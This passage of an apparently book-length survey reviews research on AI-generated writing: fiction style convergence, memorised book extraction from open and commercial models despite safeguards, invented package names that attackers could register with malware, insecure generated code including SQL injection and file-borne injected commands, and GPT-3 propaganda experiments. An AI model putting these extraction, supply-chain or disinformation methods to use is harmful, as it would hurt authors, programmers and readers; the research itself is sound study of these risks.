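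In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared versions of one OLMo model from before and after each stage of post-training. They gave each version the openings of published stories and compared its continuations with the real ones. Authors in The New Yorker tend to stay on a subject for a while and then change it abruptly. The model's changes of subject were 8% less uneven than theirs before post-training and 15% less uneven after the first stage, and they became even more regular in later stages. The prompt format also changed at the first stage, which may account for part of the increase from 8% to 15%. Neutral sentences replaced some of the surprise and conflict. The loss was greatest for New Yorker stories and smaller for amateur ones, which were already closer to the model's default style.

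The sameness extends to plot. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) took 10,272 human stories from a collection of books, derived a prompt from each, and had five models write stories from those prompts, averaging nearly 5,000 words. The narrator explained the theme outright in 77% of the generated stories and 52% of the human ones. The generated stories also lacked a subplot more often (79%, compared with 57%). The models described emotion through physical sensations far more often, using tight chests and cold sweats where a human author might simply write that someone was afraid.

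Similar patterns appear across models and languages. *Echoes in AI* (2025) reports that plot elements from one company's model also appear in continuations written by another's. According to *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026), Chinese models tend to write about a hero who sets out, conquers the enemy and triumphs. The method in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) eliminated 95% of name repetition across 20 models, but without further direction the plots still converged.

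Fine-tuning on one author's work works against these defaults. Every passage in the new training set comes from the same writer, so the model lowers its loss by giving more probability to that writer's vocabulary and rhythms and less to its usual ones. In the Chakrabarty experiment, trained readers liked prompted passages less when Pangram rated them as more machine-like. Clichés accounted for 16.4% of this effect. After fine-tuning, they accounted for 1.3%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

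Across all 30 authors, the amount of text used for fine-tuning did not predict readers' preferences. The researchers had two books by Tony Tulathimutte, for example, and 22 by Haruki Murakami. GPT-4o had probably learned many ways of writing from its general corpus, and the fine-tuning mainly changed which of them it used by default.

### Learning a style and storing a text

Learning an author's style differs from storing the author's text, and the difference appears in the model's next-token probabilities. A model that has learned a style spreads probability over many continuations that would suit the author, so repeated sampling gives different passages, whereas a model that has stored a page gives nearly all its probability at each step to the token that comes next on that page. If each correct token has a probability of 0.99, the chance of reproducing 100 tokens exactly is 0.99^100, or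 37%. At a probability of 0.5, which is already high for ordinary prose, the chance is about 1 in 10^30.

The passages in the Chakrabarty experiment imitated authors' styles. They overlapped little with the original passages, and the researchers replaced the rare output that repeated an author's words. Copyright law protects an author's expression but not their style.

Models do store some books, however. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, examined 200 books and 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, either whole or in part, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had stored the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, found that commercial models can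 also reproduce stored books despite their safeguards. In some cases they recovered nearly entire books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a score of 95.8% for one.

Fine-tuning can make a model reproduce text it has already stored. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that models fine-tuned only on Murakami's novels reproduced text from books by more than 30 other authors. For some books, the matches covered as much as 85–90% of the text. These percentages combine matches from many outputs, some only five words long, so they do not mean that a model recited a book from beginning to end. In tests on authors other than the one used for fine-tuning, only 5.6% of the matched words were in stretches of 50 words or more. Still, the longest stretches exceeded 460 words, which coincidence cannot explain.

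A reader therefore cannot tell from a generated sentence alone whether it is new or reproduced from the training data. The original GPT-4o reproduced very little text in these tests, never more than 26 words in a row, so a model's ordinary output is a poor guide to what it has stored.

### From 450 words to a whole book

Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that a short passage isolates the voice and quality an author must sustain throughout a longer work. People write novels piece by piece, and companies such as Sudowrite already help customers assemble books from generated passages. The researchers accept that the models they tested could not keep a plot coherent over thousands of words without help, but expect this to change.

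Long generated books are on sale. *StoryScope* cites an analysis in which the detector Pangram flagged nearly 20% of a sample of 14,000 self-published Amazon novels as largely generated. In March 2026 the publisher Hachette withdrew the horror novel *Shy Girl* after a detector attributed about 78% of it to AI. Detectors make mistakes, though, and the presence of such books on Amazon does not show that readers like them.

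However, the experiment's instructions told both the writers and the models what happened in the passage and to whom, so neither had to invent a plot. Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge that so short a text may not show plot, character development and structure. The writers were also imitating other authors, which may not bring out their best work, and the experiment did not compare their work with passages by those authors because a judge might have recognised those passages. In a New York Times quiz, 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI-written passages, but this does not settle whether readers would prefer longer AI-written texts.

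Comparing passages in pairs also hides repetition. A reader may find Elias charming in one story and notice only by the fifth or sixth that he keeps appearing. *StoryScope* suggests that better prose would not remove this problem. After a model rewrote 278 generated stories to remove clichés and overblown phrasing, a classifier that used only narrative choices, such as subplots and flashbacks, still separated them from human stories almost as well as before.

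It matters a great deal whether fine-tuning on an author's novels would also teach a model to plot like that author. The Chakrabarty experiment could hardly have taught this, since it cut the books into excerpts of at most 650 words, and *StoryScope* tested only prompted models. Readers' preference for the fine-tuned model's writing is good evidence about a page of prose. The existing evidence on whole books leans against the models, but nobody in these studies asked readers to finish a fine-tuned model's novel.

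### Persuasion by story

Stories can change what people believe. Researchers who study this often measure transportation, the feeling of being absorbed in a story, and counterarguing, silently raising objections to it. Absorbed readers tend to object less, which makes them easier to persuade.

For *Can AI tell good stories?*, Chu and Liu (2024) took human-written stories from earlier research on persuasion and had ChatGPT (using GPT-4) write its own versions from descriptions of them. They compared the two sets in three experiments and labelled half of the stories as AI-written. They reported over 2,000 participants in an article for Down To Earth.

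The generated stories were about as persuasive as the human-written ones. Readers raised fewer objections to the generated stories in the first and third experiments and about as many in the second. They were less absorbed by the generated version in the second experiment and equally absorbed in the other two. Labeling a story as AI-generated had a more consistent effect than whether AI had actually written it. Chu and Liu report that the label made readers less absorbed, more inclined to object and less likely to adopt beliefs in line with the story.

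Two of these comparisons had 348 and 386 participants. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) later combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that models and people differed in persuasiveness by only 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). Results varied considerably between studies, and most studies tested arguments or conversations instead of stories. Even when a model's story is as persuasive as a person's, both may have little effect on readers.

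### Invented testimony

A reader of a novel knows that its narrator does not exist. The novel may change the reader's view of war or illness, but it does not present its events as evidence. Someone who posts an invented account of a vaccine injury under a made-up patient's name does present the events as evidence. The account is false even if every medical detail is plausible, and it is disinformation if the person posts it to deceive.

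Not all experiments on generated first-person accounts test this kind of deception. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), participants read emotional letters about climate change in the voice of a person from the future. The letters increased empathy but did not consistently change behaviour, and making the writer the reader's own future child added little. The results are better evidence about fiction than about fabricated testimony, because nobody could mistake a letter from the future for a real document.

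In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025), readers of AI-written stories that focused on personal experience reported more respect and trust towards people with different views than readers of stories that focused on opinions. Only 38.8% of the first group suspected that the stories were generated, compared with 28.0% of a control group whose material was not. When the researchers then revealed the source, several participants were upset, and some felt scammed. For these readers, at least, part of the effect had depended on believing that a real person had written the story.

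The AI label that weakened Chu and Liu's stories offers little protection here, because a person who fabricates testimony has no reason to add one. Chu and Liu suggest that a lack of lived experience may limit AI as a storyteller, but a fabricator can put names, places and symptoms into the prompt. Fabricated testimony is also easier for a model to write than a novel, because it needs little plot and can be as short as the passages with which the fine-tuned GPT-4o outdid trained writers.

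## Insecure code and invented software packages

Unlike news and fiction, code runs on a computer, so some mistakes show up at once. A program with a misspelled command stops with an error message, whereas an article with the wrong death toll looks just like a correct one. Other coding mistakes are as hard to notice as the wrong death toll, because the program gives the right results until somebody attacks it.

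### From web pages to Codex

The web pages in GPT-3's training corpus included some program code, and a model can predict the next token of a program just as it does in prose. GPT-3 could write simple programs from a short description, although OpenAI had not trained it specifically for programming. This encouraged Chen, Tworek and colleagues to train Codex, a family of models of up to 12 billion parameters, which they describe in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). They collected code from 54 million public repositories (project folders) on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and filtered out files that looked machine-generated, had very long lines or contained few letters and digits. This left 159 gigabytes of Python code. None of the filters checked whether the code was secure.

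To test Codex, Chen and colleagues wrote 164 short programming problems with unit tests, which run the generated code and compare its output with the right answer. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems on the first attempt, and a GPT-3 model of the same size solved none. When Codex made 100 attempts at each problem, at least one attempt passed the tests for 70.2% of the problems. News articles can't be checked this way, because there is no test to run on 100 generated articles about a fire to find which has the right death toll.

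Much of this work has since passed to coding agents, which are language models that can also read and edit a project's files and run commands. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's report that agents generate 75% of its new code, and a 2026 survey of over 15,000 professional developers, 68% of whom used such agents daily at work.

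### Package names that do not exist

Programmers usually rely on packages, ready-made pieces of software that they install from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Code generated by language models often relies on packages too, but sometimes one of those packages does not exist.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often language models invent software packages when writing code. They tested 13 open models, which anyone can download, and three commercial models from OpenAI. About half of the prompts were questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. The 16 models produced 576,000 code samples. The researchers collected package names from the installation commands in these samples, and also asked each model which packages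 its code and the original task required. They then checked every name against lists of packages on PyPI and npm.

Of the 2.23 million package names, 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist. Many were repeats, leaving 205,474 different invented names. The rate was 5.2% for the commercial models and 21.7% for the open ones. The overall rate was close to that of the open models because they made up most of the sample. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.6%, and the best open model had 13.6%.

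Spracklen and colleagues also took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name reappeared all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never reappeared for 39%. A name that keeps reappearing is one of the model's most probable continuations, not an unlucky draw during sampling. Restricting sampling to more probable tokens therefore did not lower the rate of invented names, although very high temperatures raised it sharply.

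The researchers leave the underlying cause open. It may partly be the same as for the birthdays that Kalai and colleagues studied. Package names follow conventions, such as joining the name of a task to the name of a file format. A model can learn these conventions from its corpus, but they do not determine which names somebody has registered. Simple misspellings account for little of the problem, since only 13% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real one. Another 9% were the names of real JavaScript packages.

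### When somebody registers the name

An invented package name is mostly harmless while nobody has registered it, because the installation fails and the programmer has to look for another package. But anyone can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload. If an attacker publishes malicious software under the invented name, the same line of generated code installs it without an error message, and the package can then run its own code on the programmer's computer.

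The model's output is identical in both cases, so a programmer cannot tell them apart by reading it more carefully. Checking the name against the registry does not help either, because the attacker's package is now listed there. The repetition that Spracklen and colleagues found increases the risk, since a name that a model suggests repeatedly will reach many users.

The security researcher Bar Lanyado tested whether people would install such a package. According to Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Lanyado published a harmless package under a name that models had repeatedly invented, and counted 30,000 downloads in three months. This shows demand for the name, but it does not measure how many people had followed a model's suggestion.

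Attackers do not seem to be registering many of the package names that models invent. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) followed 2,282 names invented by recent models. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of them (1%), one of which contained malicious software. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and researchers sometimes reserve such names to protect users. The models also suggested at least 23 names of malicious packages that the registries had previously removed.

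In the same study, Churilov repeated the measurement by Spracklen and colleagues, using their original prompts on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions were invented. The best commercial models have therefore hardly improved since GPT-4 Turbo, but the one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.8% and was no longer an outlier. The comparison is rough because Churilov took the names from the generated code and its installation commands instead of asking the models to list packages. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so a malicious package with one of those names could reach users of several companies' products.

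Smaller open models still do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight of them invented 24.7% of their Python package names on average. Retrieving real package names cut this to 11.5%. Spracklen and colleagues had reduced one model's rate from 16.1% to 2.7% by fine-tuning it on answers that contained only real packages, but its score on the 164 Codex problems fell from 51% to 25%. Churilov did not test agents that can consult a registry while they work, and these may invent far fewer package names.

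### Common code and secure code

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, and it often has no effect on ordinary use. Suppose a shop's website looks up customers by name. The program can paste whatever the visitor types into a database command, or it can send the command and the name to the database separately. Both versions work when the visitor types an ordinary name. But in the first version, a visitor can type text that the database treats as a further command, perhaps one that reveals other customers' records. Programmers call this SQL injection, after the language of the commands.

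In June 2021, GitHub introduced Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on a descendant of Codex. For *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) gave it 89 unfinished programs, each with an obvious completion that could contain a known type of weakness. About 40% of the 1,689 programs completed with Copilot's suggestions were vulnerable. The researchers had deliberately chosen situations where a mistake was likely, so this is not the rate for code in general.

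Copilot suggested the most likely code rather than the best. Pearce and colleagues think it reproduced the bugs that were most visible in public repositories, though nobody had measured how common these were in its training data. Their clearest example is MD5, a method that programmers no longer consider secure for scrambling stored passwords. Old projects that use it remain on GitHub, and Copilot kept suggesting it.

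*Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) describes a 2023 replication that found the share of insecure suggestions had fallen from 36.5% to 27.3%.

### Programmers who trust the assistant

An insecure suggestion does no harm if the programmer notices and corrects it. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) tested this with 47 people, mostly students. They gave 33 of them an assistant that used Codex, and the other 14 worked without one. Everyone could search the web. For each of five tasks, the table shows the share of participants who wrote a fully secure answer.

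| Task | With assistant | Without assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message digitally (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a person to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

In the third task, the assistant often produced code that checked whether a file's path began with the name of the permitted folder. A path can begin that way and still lead outside the folder. The code opened permitted files correctly, so a participant who tested it on a few of them would have seen nothing wrong.

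Participants with the assistant nevertheless rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the control group rated theirs. Among participants with the assistant, those who gave insecure answers trusted it more. For the folder task, their average trust rating was 4.0, compared with 1.5 for those who gave secure answers. One participant, unsure about a detail of the encryption, decided to test it later and added, "I'll trust my AI for now".

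The evidence on trust is more consistent than the evidence on security, which comes from a small experiment. When the researchers pooled the tasks and controlled for participants' backgrounds, the assistant's effect on security narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The figures for the database task also conflict. Perry and colleagues report that 36% of the assistant group and 7% of the control group wrote code open to SQL injection, but their results table lists 21% of the control group's answers as insecure, a category they define by SQL injection.

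Sandoval and colleagues found a smaller effect. According to *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*, people in their experiment who wrote C code with an assistant introduced only 10% more security bugs than a control group. This is compatible with Perry's results, since Perry's participants did no worse with the assistant on the task in C. Both experiments used early models that suggested pieces of code, whereas someone who hands a whole task to an agent in 2026 may never read the code.

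### Security tests in 2026

Models now write working code far more reliably than Codex did, but the security of their code has not improved as much. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) took 150 vulnerabilities from real software and removed the code around them. They removed three different amounts of code for each vulnerability, from a single function to a large part of the project, making 450 tasks. They then asked six agents to write the missing code from a description of what it should do, with no mention of security. Hidden tests checked whether the new code worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it.

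The agents' code worked in 74% to 91% of the tasks. The most successful model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and withstood the attack in 25.1% of them. These results show that working code is weak evidence of secure code, but they do not mean that three quarters of all generated programs are insecure, because the tasks were unusually difficult. Each came from a place where a vulnerability had already occurred, and the researchers favoured complicated cases.

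In one attempt, the Chinese model Kimi K3 wrote a component that imports uploaded files, with a security flaw that a programmer might not notice. The agent tested the component with 33 checks of its own and fixed a bug that they revealed. The component passed all 14 hidden tests of its function but failed all four security tests, because it acted on commands that an attacker could place in an uploaded file.

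Some failures come from memorization, which also allowed Cooper and colleagues to extract novels from language models. Wu and colleagues had security experts examine 120 failed attempts and found that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced a project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability.

The security of existing code also affects the code that agents write. Sun and colleagues had agents fill a gap in real C and C++ projects, varying only the security of similar code elsewhere in the project. When that code was insecure, the share of secure answers was 35 percentage points lower on average. This part of the study covers just 20 pairs of tasks, but the share was lower for every agent. Existing code seems to work like the examples in a few-shot prompt. As agents write more of a project, their own insecure code can become an example for later tasks.

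Asking models for secure code helps. Wu and colleagues added one sentence to every task, requesting code free of plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, and two other models gained about 16 percentage points, though a fourth gained only one. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. Models can therefore often write or recognise secure code but do not reliably produce it when the user asks only for code that works, which suggests that much of the insecure code does not come from a lack of knowledge.

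Evidence is mixed on whether newer models write more secure code. Sun and colleagues cite research in which newer models produce fewer vulnerabilities. But Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) found no improvement over four years, with an average security pass rate of 56% across more than 100 models. Of the 11 new models tested, GPT-5.5 scored highest at 68%, and six scored between 50% and 53%. Veracode sells security tools, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but its finding is consistent with the gap between function and security that Wu and colleagues measured independently.

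### Tests and proofs

Software developers can check generated code by running it thousands of times, which editors cannot do with generated news. They can also add tests that imitate known attacks, as Wu and colleagues did. But tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try, and attackers look for inputs that nobody tested.

Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to show that a program has a stated property for every input that the proof covers. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that language models are well suited to writing such proofs because it does not matter if they make things up. A small program called a proof checker examines every step and rejects an invalid proof, however convincing it sounds, and the model has to try again.

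Proving code correct by hand is too expensive for most software. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took experts about 20 person-years. Kleppmann expects AI to make verification much cheaper, and would prefer generated code with a proof of correctness to handwritten code.

Each proof covers only the property someone has specified. Some properties are easy to state, such as that a program never reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. The agents in Wu's study also avoided memory errors more often than any other type of flaw, in 34% of attempts. They prevented programs from revealing information that should have been withheld in only 0.7%. To prove that a program keeps such information private, someone must first specify which information is private and who may see it, and the task descriptions in Wu's study left this out. A proof about one package also doesn't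 protect a programmer whose generated code installs a different one under an invented name.

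## Experiments with GPT-3 as a writer of propaganda

Propaganda works only if it changes what people believe, so researchers have to test it on readers. They began doing so with GPT-3 in 2021, two years after OpenAI first warned that people might use its models to write propaganda.

### OpenAI's expectations in 2019 and 2020

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the uses the company feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and faked social media posts. GPT-2 was a much weaker writer than a professional propagandist. It usually needed a few attempts to produce a good sample, did reasonably well only about half the time even on familiar topics such as Brexit, and sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water.

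OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, publishing progressively larger versions so that outsiders could study each one before the next appeared. The 124-million-parameter version came out in February, the 345-million version in May and the 774-million version in August. Partners in security and AI research had earlier access to the larger ones. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019), misuse of the August version could still have changed the plan, but the full model followed in November. OpenAI knew that other researchers could build something similar, so holding back the larger versions could only delay access to such models.

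Little of the misuse that OpenAI feared had happened by 2020, when Brown and colleagues introduced GPT-3. They had been monitoring online forums where people discuss misinformation tactics and computer fraud. Talk of misusing language models had risen with the press coverage of GPT-2, but afterwards they found fewer experiments and no successful use. Because state-sponsored groups do not plan in public, they also consulted professional threat analysts. The analysts had seen no discernible change since GPT-2 in the operations that stood to gain from using language models. Nobody had convincingly shown that the models wrote better propaganda than existing methods did, and ways of controlling their content were still crude.

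This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because an operation that used a model well would have produced text that looked human, as GPT-3's news articles did in Brown's detection test. A year later, Micah Musser of Georgetown University still thought nobody had a good way to know whether such operations existed, according to Breaking Defense's *Researchers Warn Of 'Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence-Generated Disinformation At Scale* (2021).

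Brown and colleagues also argued that unreliable output limits how far an operation can grow. Suppose a social media bot writes coherent posts 99% of the time. In a batch of 10,000 posts, about 100 will be incoherent, and somebody has to read all 10,000 to find them. At ten seconds a post, that takes about 28 hours. Writing the posts by hand at two minutes each would take about 333 hours, so the model saves most of the work, but the reading time still grows in proportion to the number of posts.

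The operator could also publish everything without reading it. If 100 accounts each published 100 of the posts, about 63 of the accounts would publish at least one incoherent post, because the chance of 100 coherent posts in a row is 37%. How much this matters depends on the campaign. One garbled post might expose an account posing as a local journalist, but hardly anyone would notice it on an anonymous account that constantly posts slogans.

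Brown and colleagues expected that researchers would eventually develop models consistent and steerable enough to be of more interest to malicious users. They were right, since by 2024 OpenAI had confirmed that several state actors had used its models in covert influence operations (cited in Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, 2024).

### Six disinformation tasks

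OpenAI gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) free access to GPT-3. Ben Buchanan, Andrew Lohn, Micah Musser and Katerina Sedova spent six months at CSET trying to produce disinformation with it, and published the results as *Truth, Lies, and Automation* in 2021. They divided the work of a disinformation campaign into six tasks.

| Task | What GPT-3 had to write | CSET's assessment |
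|---|---|---|
| Reiteration | Short, varied messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Excellent, with little human involvement |
| Elaboration | A medium-length story from a short prompt, such as a headline | Good, and consistent after fine-tuning |
| Manipulation | A news article rewritten from a different point of view | Reasonably good, in a small test |
| Seeding | New stories that could start a conspiracy theory | Easily imitated the style, with unknown effects on followers |
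| Wedging | Messages aimed at members of particular groups, often to deepen divisions | Credible within minutes, with a human's help |
| Persuasion | Messages to change people's views, some tailored to their politics | Changed some survey respondents' positions, with a human's help |

Most of these verdicts are the researchers' own judgements of the text. Only the persuasion task included a survey of its effect on readers.

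Few-shot prompting was enough for short messages. When the team gave GPT-3 five recent tweets from CSET's account, it wrote more in the same style. The American conspiracy theory QAnon grew out of cryptic posts by an anonymous author called Q. According to the report, as quoted by Vice, the vague and sometimes nonsensical style of these posts suited GPT-3, especially when it had trouble staying consistent.

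GPT-3 had more trouble with longer texts. For the elaboration task, the team gave it headlines from The New York Times, The Epoch Times and China's Global Times, and used a classifier to check whether each article it wrote matched its outlet's style. For The New York Times, only 52% did, according to an interview with Lohn on CSET's website. The much smaller GPT-2 did better after fine-tuning, which Lohn said took half an hour. This fits the later experiments on fiction, in which fine-tuning on one author's books worked much better than prompting. The team also found that GPT-3 was easier to control with extreme headlines than with neutral ones, which produced less consistent results. A strongly slanted headline probably leaves fewer likely ways for the article to continue.

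A person could remove the remaining mistakes. In an article about the June 2020 protests in Lafayette Park, next to the White House, GPT-3 called President Trump "Mayor Trump". The team checked the article for such errors before showing it to colleagues at CSET. Most of them had difficulty telling whether a person had written it.

CSET therefore concluded that GPT-3 would help human propagandists but not replace them. According to Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021), the researchers did not think any existing system could replace the whole Internet Research Agency, the Russian company whose staff posed as ordinary Americans online around the 2016 election. They imagined a smaller organisation whose managers give instructions to a model and choose the best results. Buchanan added that operators could try many versions of a message and keep the ones that worked.

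### The survey and its critics

For the persuasion task, GPT-3 wrote short statements for and against two policies, the withdrawal of American troops from Afghanistan and sanctions on China. The researchers selected which statements to use and surveyed 1,171 Americans. *AI Writes False News Remarkably Well With Little Human Input* (Dunhill, 2021) reports that respondents found the statements at least somewhat convincing 63% of the time, and 70% of the time when a statement agreed with their existing view.

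In the result that made headlines, the share of respondents opposed to sanctions on China doubled after they read five messages, according to CSET's summary. Breaking Defense reports that readers were 50% more likely to oppose sanctions than a control group, and Dunhill gives 54% for a policy that the article does not name. A doubling would make them 100% more likely, so these figures cannot all describe the same comparison. The size of the change is also unclear without the starting point, because a doubling could mean a rise from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%. The figures also do not show whether a person making the same points would have been less persuasive. Musser stressed that it was uncertain how long the effects would last.

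Within days of the first press reports, The Next Web's *GPT-3's ability to 'write disinformation' is being wildly overstated by the media* (2021) praised the research but criticized the coverage. It argued that GPT-3's short messages needed heavy human selection and that a person could invent a good lie more quickly and cheaply. It added that troll farms already knew which talking points worked and could use simple software to collect the most popular statements from a radical forum.

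The argument about cost is good for a campaign that needs only a few slogans in a language its staff write well, but weaker for one that needs thousands of differently worded messages. The Next Web also exaggerated when it described GPT-3 as at least as likely to produce gibberish as a sensible sentence, since readers in Brown's test would have noticed that much gibberish.

Like the team's critics, Buchanan did not think that GPT-3 could reliably write coherent and persuasive articles much longer than a tweet. The team did not test GPT-3's articles on the volunteers, so the survey did not show whether a full article by GPT-3 could persuade anyone, or how GPT-3 would compare with a professional propagandist.

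### Rewriting Russian and Iranian propaganda

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, took up both questions. They chose articles because models usually do worse on longer texts, which made this a relatively hard test. For comparison, they used six English-language articles of 151 to 308 words that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably aligned with the Russian or Iranian state. The researchers summarised the main claim of each article in a sentence:

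- Most American drone strikes in the Middle East have targeted civilians.
- Sanctions on Iran and Russia have helped the United States to control European businesses and governments.
- The United States faked reports of a Syrian chemical attack to justify attacking an air base.
- Western sanctions have caused a shortage of medical supplies in Syria.
- The United States attacked targets in Syria to gain control of an oil-rich region.
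- Saudi Arabia promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border.

Goldstein and colleagues describe several of these claims as false or debatable, so agreeing with one does not always mean believing a falsehood.

The researchers again used few-shot prompting to produce GPT-3's versions. Each prompt contained three propaganda articles on unrelated topics and one or two sentences from the original article that stated its main point. GPT-3 wrote three articles on each topic, 18 in all. They discarded outputs that were much shorter or longer than the human-written articles and kept the rest. A propagandist with little time and poor English could have done something similar in 2021.

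In December 2021, the researchers surveyed 8,221 American adults, recruited by a survey company to match the population in geography and demographics. They excluded people who failed attention checks or finished in under three minutes. Each participant first rated their agreement with four of the six claims without reading about them. Participants then read an article on each of the other two topics, one about Syria and one not, and rated their agreement with those claims. The ratings given without an article served as the control.

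| What participants had read | Agreed with the claim | Difference from no article |
|---|---|---|
| No article | 24.4% | |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% | 23.0 points |
| GPT-3's articles | 43.5% | 19.1 points |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% | 21.2 points |
| GPT-3's articles from an edited prompt | 46.4% | 22.0 points |
| Best of three articles from an edited prompt | 52.7% | 28.3 points |

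GPT-3's unedited articles had 83% of the original propaganda's effect. The results were similar across party, ideology, news habits and demographic groups. Participants also rated GPT-3's articles at least as highly as the originals for trustworthiness and writing, though only 38.7% found the originals trustworthy and only 52.4% thought they were well written.

The articles could have this effect without making much sense. In a newsletter review of the study, the psychologist Tom Stafford reproduces one of GPT-3's articles about drone strikes. It says that the strikes killed an average of seven people a month and four a week, but four a week would be about 17 a month. The same paragraph also gives a rate of more than ten deaths a day.

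### Editing and selection

Most of the gap in agreement between GPT-3's articles and the original propaganda came from two of the 18 GPT-3 articles, which never made the claim they were supposed to make. When Goldstein and colleagues left them out, agreement rose to 45.6%, and the remaining difference from the originals was no longer statistically significant.

Finding those two articles required reading all 18, which is about 4,000 words or twenty minutes' work. This is an example of Brown's human filter, except that one article in nine failed instead of one post in a hundred. Such filtering is a small burden for a website that publishes a few articles a day, but a much larger one for a network of bots that posts thousands of messages.

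The other improvement was to the prompt. The original propaganda contained typing and grammar mistakes, perhaps because its writers were not native English speakers. The researchers corrected the three sample articles and replaced the extract from the original propaganda with their own clear statement of the claim. GPT-3's articles were then almost as persuasive as the originals, even though no one edited them. The cleaner examples probably led to cleaner articles.

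The 52.7% figure, which seems to put GPT-3 ahead of the professionals, is less reliable. For each topic, Goldstein and colleagues chose the article that had persuaded the most participants, then reported its persuasiveness using the same participants' responses. Stafford argues that discarding the weaker articles is bound to raise the average, making the comparison with the professionals meaningless.

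The objection is largely right, because some articles score highest by luck. If three equally persuasive articles each had a typical random error of three points, the best of them would appear about 2.5 points better than it was. Choosing the best articles with one group of participants and measuring them with another would have removed this bias. But chance does not explain all the differences between articles, since one of the three about Syrian oil and two of the three about the border wall did significantly worse than the originals. A propagandist could therefore gain something by testing several versions and choosing the best, though probably less than the table suggests.

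### From a survey to a real audience

A gain of 19 percentage points is very large for a single article. If real propaganda worked this well, a government could greatly change another country's public opinion with a few widely read articles. Several features of the experiment help explain why the gain was so large.

The topics were obscure to most Americans. Few participants would have had a firm opinion on whether Saudi Arabia had offered to pay for the border wall, and many had probably never heard the claim. Someone new to the claim had only the article to go on, and could move from "neither agree nor disagree" to "agree" without abandoning an earlier belief. The experiment did not test whether GPT-3 could change long-held views.

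Participants also answered right after reading. Stafford imagines one of them reasoning that, having just learned that something is the case, they might as well agree that it could be. That would be a sensible answer to a survey question, but the agreement might not last until the evening, let alone affect a vote. Online survey participants often have little interest in the topic, and the control group had not just read an article making the claim they were rating. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore reflect what participants thought the survey expected of them.

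The survey did not show participants any opposing articles, and it gave them no familiar outlet or sender by which to judge the text. A person who read online that the United States had faked evidence of a chemical attack might also see news reports that contradicted the claim, or hear from a friend who thought it was nonsense. Knowing the source could make an article more or less convincing, since readers may trust a link from a friend and distrust an unknown website. A label saying that AI produced the text may matter less than people hope. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested such labels on policy articles and found that they made the text seem less accurate but had limited effects beyond that.

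Readers may also be more careful when their task is to look for falsehoods. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes an experiment by Spitale and colleagues in which 697 people judged whether tweets were true or false. They scored 0.92 out of 1 on false tweets by real users and 0.89 on false tweets by GPT-3. GPT-3 was therefore slightly better at misleading people, but most judgements were correct in both cases. Goldstein's participants were not told to look for falsehoods, so in this respect they were more like ordinary readers.

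Above all, the survey guaranteed that people would read the articles. If 100,000 people saw a link to one of them and 1% read the whole article, even the full effect of 19.1 percentage points would lead only 191 more people to agree with the claim.

Goldstein and colleagues still think they probably underestimated the persuasive potential of language models. Newer models write better than GPT-3, and a campaign could show the same people many articles that tell one story in different words. Readers might think the articles came from independent sources, and investigators would have more trouble connecting them. The money saved on writing could pay for more convincing fake accounts and websites.

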